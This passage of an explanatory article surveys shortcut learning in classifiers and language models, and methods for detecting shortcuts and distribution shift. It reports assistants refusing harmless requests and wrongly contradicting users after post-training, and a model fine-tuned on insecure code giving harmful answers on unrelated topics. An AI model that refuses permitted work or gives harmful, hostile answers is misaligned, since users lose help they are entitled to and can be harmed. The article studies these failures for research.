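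The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the same models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the model's size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Some changes were very large, and in one family worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. These results are good evidence that size doesn't reliably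 help on UrbanCars, but weak evidence that it hurts.

In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger models may make better use of context, which helps only if the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

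Sarridis and colleagues also recommend selecting training data carefully. Models trained on a curated set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole difference to curation, but the models' designs also differed. Models trained on either of two other datasets, one a filtered version of the other's source, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered set gave much better results on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%).

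Worst-group accuracy in a zero-shot test can also be low because the written descriptions favour one class, whatever the background. With a different set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The largest of these models is also small by current standards.

Tests on natural photographs face a similar problem. CounterAnimal, described in *SwordBench* (2026), compares photographs of animals in their usual surroundings with photographs of the same species elsewhere, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do much worse on the unusual photographs, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain the whole difference.

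### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's errors

Larger vision-language models answer open-ended questions about pictures, and nobody can list all the correlations in their training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors and attributed 1,717 to spurious features. Human annotators agreed in 194 cases.
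3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, but in one of them a person holds an umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
4. The researchers kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the misleading feature.

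This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one original picture and ten synthetic ones. The last check is lenient because a model that gets 70% of both kinds of picture right on average would show a 30-point drop by chance about 11% of the time, and a drop in any one of the three models was enough to pass.

The researchers tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original pictures | Synthetic pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
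|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The preprint's abstract gives 37.1% as the best score, but that is the best only among closed models. Two open models reached 37.9%. The published version's abstract gives 35.0%. Either way, every model did worse than random guessing on the original pictures.

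Scores below chance are possible because GPT-4o had already got these questions wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. The synthetic pictures give a fairer comparison, though they too had to pass the 30-point check. These scores don't measure how often the models make such errors in ordinary use, since the 124 cases came from nearly 56,000 questions.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little overall. When the prompt warned GPT-4o about spurious features and asked it to identify them first, its score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about chance.

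### What the model learned from fine-tuning on SpuriVerse

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on synthetic pictures for some of the spurious correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned in general to ignore the most obvious cue, and that such cues had helped it answer ordinary questions.

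Part of the gain may come from a new shortcut learned during fine-tuning. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, noticed that the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions is option B, so a model could score over 60% by always choosing B, without using the pictures. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise to 78.4%, but that figure is imprecise because the held-out test had only about 25 original questions.

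When Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Qwen2.5-VL's score without fine-tuning fell from 43.4% to 37.5%. After they fine-tuned it on 641 questions from other datasets, chosen to be hard to answer by shortcuts, its shuffled score fell further, to 34.8%. They got better results by splitting the work between two models. One receives the picture but answers only simple factual questions about it, and the other generates those questions and produces the final answer. After they trained the second model further, this arrangement scored 53.8%.

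### Models of 2026

The models in the SpuriVerse study are now well out of date. *CueClash* (November 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on spatial relations between objects, such as which is taller or whether one fits. An object's position and size in the flat picture are an easy cue, but they can mislead about the three-dimensional scene. The frontier models were right 76% to 86% of the time, but their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when the flat picture suggested the wrong answer than when it suggested the right one.

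Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of about 20 points, mostly because of questions about fit. When the frontier models got a map and coordinates instead of a picture, their gaps shrank to between 4 and 6 points. They could therefore mostly work out the relations once they had the right information. They ran at low reasoning effort, so these may not be their best scores.

Shortcuts in the tests can make newer models look better than they are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the pictures from a set of visual questions. Gemma4-31B still got every question right on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, where random guessing would get 20% right. On tasks that needed the pictures, accuracy fell by as much as 60 percentage points.

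*MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions about medical images without supplying the images. The model usually did better when the prompt implied that an image was attached than when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. The paper attributes this difference to patterns in the questions that people can't readily see, which GPT-5.1 uses less when told to guess.

### How post-training adds shortcuts

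Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. If the requests in one dataset share some incidental feature, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears. For example, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

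Haiku could evidently compute the sum, but it had apparently learned to contradict the user in response to some feature of the question that is hard to identify. The researchers asked whether 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?".

Murray and colleagues built an automated search to find more failures. A person first describes the unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request. One language model then writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as formal wording or a scientific topic. Another scores the tested model's replies from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the behaviour. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses their features more often in the next round.

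These are some of the results:

| Model | Needless code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Each percentage is the share of 75 final search results that showed the behaviour. A typical search tries 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds in each of 15 parallel runs, or up to 108,000 prompts in total. Haiku's 100% therefore means that the search found 75 failures among the tens of thousands of prompts it tried, not that Haiku refuses every harmless request. Measuring an everyday error rate would require a sample of what users actually ask. A low percentage is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed some failures.

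The failures recurred when the researchers reworded the top prompts and ran them repeatedly, with an average failure rate generally in the tens of percent. The rate was much lower when they added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude models receive in the company's apps.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developer, Ai2, publishes the post-training data, while the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish theirs. Their tracing tool takes a faulty reply, finds the training replies most similar to it, and counts which features are most common in the requests that those replies answered.

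Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded requests with unwanted code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The word therefore predicts code much as "Spielberg" predicts praise.

Another dataset paired about 250 questions that had false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with replies that corrected the premises. Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models without the corrections, or added similar questions with true premises, the models denied fewer true facts. This experiment is stronger evidence of the cause than the tracing alone, which finds only correlations.

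Such shortcuts can also lower benchmark scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most of the answers in that dataset call a software package that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, made the model use the package 50% more often and invent the package's output, so accuracy fell. Versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned such shortcuts. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others.

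### When nobody has defined the right answer

Murray and colleagues distinguish these failures from ordinary shortcut learning. A film review has a correct label, so if a classifier marks a negative review as positive because the review mentions Spielberg, any reader can see the mistake.

An assistant's training data include examples of desired behaviour but rarely show its limits. Examples of useful code don't show whether the assistant should write code for someone who describes what they do on sunny and rainy days. GPT-5.1 did, and some users might have wanted it to. Someone has to decide what the model should have done before counting errors of this kind, and another person might decide differently.

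The arithmetic example falls between the two. The question of whether 5+8=13 has a definite answer, so the reply is wrong, but the model seems to have learned poorly when to contradict people. Adding more correct sums to its training data might fix this reply without changing the same behaviour on other questions.

### Traits acquired from a narrow dataset

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when they presented the same kind of code as teaching material, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause.

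Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the result as shortcut learning. They treat a model's reply y to a prompt x as depending on a persona p, the kind of character the model writes as:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, p) P(p|x)

Every example of secretly flawed code fits a malicious persona, so fine-tuning makes that persona more probable for all prompts, including ones unrelated to code. Suppose a model gives harmful advice half the time when it writes as this persona and never otherwise. If fine-tuning raises the persona's probability on everyday questions from 0 to 8%, then 4% of the model's answers to those questions will be harmful.

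Their remedy assumes that the persona changes the weights in one consistent direction, while a complex task changes them in many. They fine-tune the model once, find the main direction of change in each set of weights, and discard the fine-tuned model. They then fine-tune the original model again and subtract that direction from every update. The method doesn't require naming the unwanted trait in advance, but it could remove something useful if the main direction comes from the task.

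In a repeat of the insecure-code experiment, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, after ordinary fine-tuning. With the new method, none were, and the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often (92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9%). When the model was trained on bad medical advice, the method reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

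The third experiment is closer to an ordinary business use, because the data were real Reddit posts about personal finance. The researchers chose them so that 70% leaned politically to the right. After ordinary fine-tuning on these posts, the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as healthcare and gun control rose from 34% to 47%. With the new method, it rose only to 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model's financial advice worse, lowering its score from 1.69 to 0.77 out of 5. With the new method the score was 0.99, still lower than before fine-tuning.

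## Can shortcuts be found before the data change?

Methods for finding shortcuts differ mainly in which of three claims they can support: that the data contain a correlation, that the classifier uses it, or that the classifier will fail because of it. In the director example, 90% of the training reviews that name the director are positive, which supports the first claim. The name adds 2.28 to a review's score, which supports the second. The third depends on films that haven't been made yet. The claims are easy to confuse, but a classifier may not use a correlation in its training data, and one that does may never be applied to data on which it fails.

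### Training on part of the input

A partial-input test trains a classifier on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to give the answer. If the classifier still does much better than guessing, the dataset leaks the label through that part. One example is Verma's fake-news classifier that used only an article's subject label.

The best-known example concerns natural language inference. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the label using only the workers' sentences. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples and 53.9% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would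 have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

The workers' habits caused the leak. To contradict a sentence, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentences that followed from the original tended to be short and use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, because they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of what follows from a sentence about two dogs running through a field.

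Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the label in sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns that the workers' sentences lack.

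A partial-input test that fails doesn't clear a dataset, because a shortcut may require both parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of a pair:

| | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in first sentence | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
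| C in first sentence | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E in first sentence | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so it is useless alone, but any two together give the answer.

Real data contain such combinations too. On SNLI, a BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the first sentence, it scored 74.6%, which is equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, it learned that a crying boy contradicts a first sentence whose last noun is "camera", apparently because in the training data children facing a camera are usually smiling.

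### Changing one thing and watching the prediction

Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that models given both sentences relied heavily on the leak. The best of the three models they tested correctly classified 93.4% of the SNLI examples that their simple classifier had got right from the second sentence alone, and 72.7% of the others. That gap is only indirect evidence, because examples without telltale words may be harder for other reasons.

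A substitution test, which changes one feature and compares the predictions, is more direct. In the director example, deleting the name from a complaining review lowers the probability of a positive label from 69% to 19%, which reverses the classifier's answer. Deleting it from a praising review lowers the probability from 97% to 79%, and the answer stays positive. A tester who tried only praising reviews and looked only at the final labels would miss the shortcut. The test works while the director's films are still good, so it can reveal the reliance on the name before the classifier loses any accuracy.

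In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used the opposite design. They kept the sentence that leaked the label and rewrote the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally came with a sentence about a girl walking an ox in a green field. They rewrote that second sentence to place the girl and the ox in the Sahara, so the first sentence now followed from it instead of contradicting it.

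RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A model that judged by the leak alone would have got most of them wrong, so RoBERTa must have used both sentences. But accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the answer from "neither" to "follows", so the leak may still have influenced some answers. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on one part of it, depending on the task and data.

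*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the same approach to test models that judge which step caused an AI agent to fail. The test moves one cue within the record of the agent's work but leaves the error where it was, so a model that changes its answer must be responding to the cue.

For pictures, a program can search for a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender did this with a classifier trained to recognize smiles in photographs with a watermark, which was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one picture, the program turned up the corners of the mouth. In another, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, which exposed the shortcut. The changes must be realistic because faint noise can also reverse an answer without revealing anything about the features a classifier relies on.

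### Marking the influential parts of an input

A substitution test requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. Attribution methods can suggest which features to test by dividing a classifier's score among the parts of an input. This is simple for logistic regression, because the score is already a sum with a separate term for each feature.

Layer-wise relevance propagation extends the idea to neural networks. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions:

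Rᵢⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and Rᵢⱼ is the relevance that i receives from j. If a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. The process ends at the pixels, whose relevances form a heat map. For the smile classifier, many of the heat maps highlighted the watermark.

A heat map shows how one method divides the classifier's score among the pixels, but not what the classifier would do if a highlighted part were different. It also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the shape of a cell and the colour of its stain. And because some inputs don't contain the shortcut, a person might look at many maps that show nothing wrong before finding a suspicious one.

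### Grouping examples by strategy

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the heat maps automatically. It links each map to the ones most similar to it, then uses these links to place similar maps close together in a low-dimensional space. Clusters in that space should correspond to different ways the network reaches a decision. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. The zeros formed two clusters, one for those the network recognized by colour and one for those it recognized by shape.

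Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, on nine datasets. Eight had 1,000 images each, and their smallest groups had 10. The method worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the boldness of the watermark, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in a minority group that really had 10 members, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. In a hair-colour task where the shortcut was gender, the researchers couldn't find usable groups. For five of the nine datasets, they obtained labels good enough for their further experiments.

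Shortcuts are difficult to find partly because other patterns can stand out more than the intended one. In tissue images from two hospitals, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, not by the difference in staining. In the hair-colour task, it grouped faces by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the study had no labels to check this.

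Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps and outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

### Naming shortcuts in sound recordings

Clusters and heat maps still need a person to interpret them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used language models to describe the evidence. They silenced short segments of a recording to find which ones affected the classifier's answer, and kept the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained. Another language model then summarized the descriptions of 30 recordings per class, and the researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six audio models supported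 it.

To test the method, they trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for all other classes, so a classifier that never detected the target would score 0.5.

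| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Concept found for the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | None ("Continuous Sound") |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut, and none of the second sounds for five classifiers trained without them, so it raised no false alarms by the researchers' criterion. But the lists also included stray concepts, such as "Explosion" for applause and "Sneezing" for dogs, which someone would have to rule out by listening. "Continuous Sound" might have helped a careful listener identify the wind.

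### From proposed patterns to tested ones

The most complete search so far covers text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that looks for correlations in the data and then tests whether a classifier uses them. Unlike Wang and Culotta's word classifier, it doesn't learn from words that people have marked. For natural language inference it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
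2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description. After corrections and the removal of near-duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.
3. The program ran each rule on 5,000 labelled examples and tested whether the pattern went with a particular label more often than chance would explain. Patterns that passed had to pass again on examples held back for this purpose. The program kept the ten with the highest scores.
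4. It then looked at examples in which a pattern pointed to the wrong label. If the classifier chose that label unusually often, the pattern went on to the final test.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed the removal and Qwen3-32B checked the label. The program counted a pattern as used if removing it significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

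Running the language models cost less than $10. The final test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and for each model the same patterns were confirmed in all three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 2.86 means that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
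|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| An absolute word such as "all" in one sentence and "none" in the other | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

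The last pattern has the strongest correlation in the data, but the test didn't confirm that either model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. RoBERTa's results on the fourth pattern support that conclusion better, because the test of the last pattern had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples. The last pattern's average effect on BERT was almost as large as that of negation, which had 421 pairs.

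### Use of a feature doesn't make it spurious

The program also searched two sets of film reviews and selected ten patterns from each, all consisting of opinion words such as "terrible" and "brilliant". Thirteen of these patterns had enough examples to test. By the program's standard, BERT used none of the 13, and removing them changed its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

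Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words. A negative review usually contains complaints besides "terrible", so a classifier can use the word and still give the same answer without it.

In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the program found ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which are plausible shortcuts to a toxic label. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good reasons to call a comment toxic. The edits measure whether a classifier uses a feature, but a person who understands the task must still judge whether the feature is spurious, as with "not" and "pizza".

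### What a search can miss

A search can find only the kinds of patterns it is able to express. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched the same comments for single words, the ten strongest were all insults, and none of the eight identities recorded in the dataset appeared. UNMASK's rules can also combine words, compare lengths and count shared words, so it found six of the eight but missed "male" and "female". These rules are lines of code, and they can't reliably recognize sarcasm, topic or writing style. On one set of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the data had no shortcuts or the patterns were the wrong kind to find them.

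Rare features are also hard to find, because they occur in too few examples to pass a strict significance test. Suppose a director's name occurs in 10 of 5,000 reviews, nine of them positive. If half of all reviews are positive, a split at least this uneven happens by chance about 2% of the time. That looks significant for one name, but a program that tests hundreds of patterns needs a stricter threshold. The inference experiment used a threshold of about 0.4%, which this name would not meet.

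An edit may change more than one feature, so the measured effect of one pattern can include the effects of others. In one edit, GPT-4o replaced a claim that "no one knows" a style of building with the claim that the style is unknown. This and a few other changes removed four of the ten patterns at once. In the comments, removing interjections made a significant difference to BERT only when the edits also removed other patterns.

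An edit can also alter the meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that five had weakened the relation between the sentences, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". A classifier's confidence in a contradiction should fall after such a change, but the test would count that drop as evidence of a shortcut.

### From use to failure

Even a sound test of whether a classifier uses a shortcut doesn't predict how badly the classifier will fail. By UNMASK's test, BERT and RoBERTa both used shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. On the HANS pairs in which all the words are shared but the second sentence doesn't follow, BERT got 9.5% right and RoBERTa 80.5%. On the other two kinds of misleading pair, RoBERTa got only 30.2% and 40.7% right, though it still did far better than BERT.

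The edits tested examples in which the shared words pointed to the right answer. Removing a helpful cue can make a classifier less confident, but it doesn't show whether the classifier will follow the cue or the meaning when they conflict. Testing that requires examples like those in HANS, which people can write only once they suspect a particular shortcut. The number of errors in practice then depends on how common such conflicts become, which we can't determine from the old data.

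## Can falling accuracy be noticed without new labels?

A website can collect thousands of new film reviews overnight, but labelling them takes people and money. It would help to be able to detect a drop in a classifier's accuracy from the reviews alone. Several methods exist for this, and some work well on some kinds of shift, but none can work on all of them.

### Two worlds with the same reviews

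After the director's poor films, 32% of the reviews that name the director have a praising tone and 68% have a complaining tone. At least two different situations could produce these figures.

In one world, the director's fans have become pickier. They grumble more but still recommend the films, so P(y|x) is the same as before, with 97% of the praising reviews and 69% of the complaining ones positive. The classifier labels every review that contains the director's name as positive, so it is right 0.32 × 97% + 0.68 × 69% = 78% of the time. In the other world, the films are bad, only 20% of the reviews are positive, and the classifier is right 20% of the time.

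The two features have the same distribution in both worlds, so any calculation based on them alone gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. A person who read the full reviews could tell the worlds apart, but that amounts to labelling the reviews.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new P(x) exactly can work out the new accuracy of any given classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(y|x). Collecting more unlabelled data can't replace those assumptions, because it only improves the estimate of the new P(x).

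Sometimes the inputs don't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs and no one else. In the old data, half the patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu cough, as do 10% of the others, so the classifier is right 85% of the time. Now the share of patients who cough falls from 45% to 17%. Under label shift, coughing is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it, so only 10% now have flu and accuracy has risen to 89%. Under covariate shift, flu is as common as before among patients who cough and among those who don't, so accuracy has fallen to 83%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

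### A bound with one unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting. For a classifier h, with S for the old data and T for the new, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√[(2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

- ε_S(h) is the error on the old data, which a held-out test measures.
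- d is the divergence between the old and new inputs. Take any two classifiers from the family under consideration and compare how often they disagree on the old inputs and on the new ones. The largest such difference, doubled, is d. It requires no labels, and people usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error in d. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, and D is the family's flexibility, as in Vapnik's bound.
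- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any one classifier in the family can achieve.

Nobody can measure λ without labels from the new setting, because λ includes error in that setting. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, since a large λ means no classifier in the family does well in both settings.

The reviews that name the director show why λ matters. If the distributions are known exactly, there is no sampling error to add. The old error is 10%. The share of complaints has risen from 26% to 68%, so ½d is 42 points. The best single rule for both periods is to follow the tone, which is wrong 20% of the time in each, so λ, the sum of the two error rates, is 40%. The bound is therefore 92%, and the true error is 80%. Without λ, the sum would be 52%, which is below the true error.

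The bound is also too loose to use as an estimate. For a linear rule on tone and name, with 10,000 old and 10,000 new reviews of all kinds and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is 32 points. The whole bound is about 96%, while the true error is 23%.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A more modest aim is to detect that the inputs have changed at all. A two-sample test does this by calculating how often two samples from the same distribution would differ as much as the old and new inputs do. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The researchers altered the test pictures in ten ways, such as rotating them, adding noise or removing examples of one class. They also varied the strength of the change and the share of pictures it affected.

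Tests on raw pictures have to compare hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so the researchers also tried simpler summaries. This table shows how often some of the tests detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations:

| What the test compared | 10 new pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
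| The classifier's final labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second classifier at telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's own probabilities, which anyone running it already has, worked best for detecting the change. Detection was harder when the change affected only 10% of the pictures.

Tests on single features would miss the change in the director example, which affects only 5% of reviews. Both before and after the change, 5% of reviews name the director and half contain complaints. Only the share that do both changes, rising from 1.3% to 3.4% of all reviews. A test on the two cues together would detect this easily. Even in a sample of 20 new reviews that name the director, about 14 would be expected to contain complaints instead of 5. But someone has to think of testing that pair, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words contains about 200 million pairs.

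The classifier gives each combination of tone and name its own probability, so its probabilities can reveal the change even if no one has chosen that pair to check. With 1,000 new reviews, a chi-squared test on how often each of the four probabilities occurs would almost certainly detect the shift. A test on the final labels would usually miss it, because the share of positive labels rises only from 51.3% to 53.4%.

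The number of new reviews needed to detect a shift also depends on the test. Rabanser and colleagues compared probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. That gap is only 2.1 points here, so the test would need several thousand new reviews.

A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other. Their statistical tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion, but it didn't reduce accuracy either.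 Since real data rarely stay exactly the same, a sensitive test on enough data will keep detecting changes that don't matter.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

One can estimate accuracy on the new data from the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses, instead of testing for change. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. If it is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy.

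In the director example, the classifier is calibrated on the old data. Its average confidence and accuracy on reviews with the name were both 90%. After the poor films, its average confidence on these reviews is 78%, but its accuracy is 20%. The 78% would be a correct estimate of accuracy if the fans had become pickier instead, because averaging the old probabilities assumes that P(y|x) hasn't changed. Over all reviews, average confidence falls only from 80.5% to 79.9%, while accuracy falls to 77%.

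Neural networks calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new data, so Garg and colleagues use confidence differently. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a confidence threshold on old labelled data so that the share of examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right on 90% of the old examples, 10% of them fall below the threshold. If 25% of the new examples fall below it, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75% on the new data.

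ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, across shifts that included altered photographs, new collections of pictures and the WILDS datasets. ATC can therefore be useful even though the classifier's confidence is not a reliable probability. But it still gives the same estimate for the pickier fans as for the bad films.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

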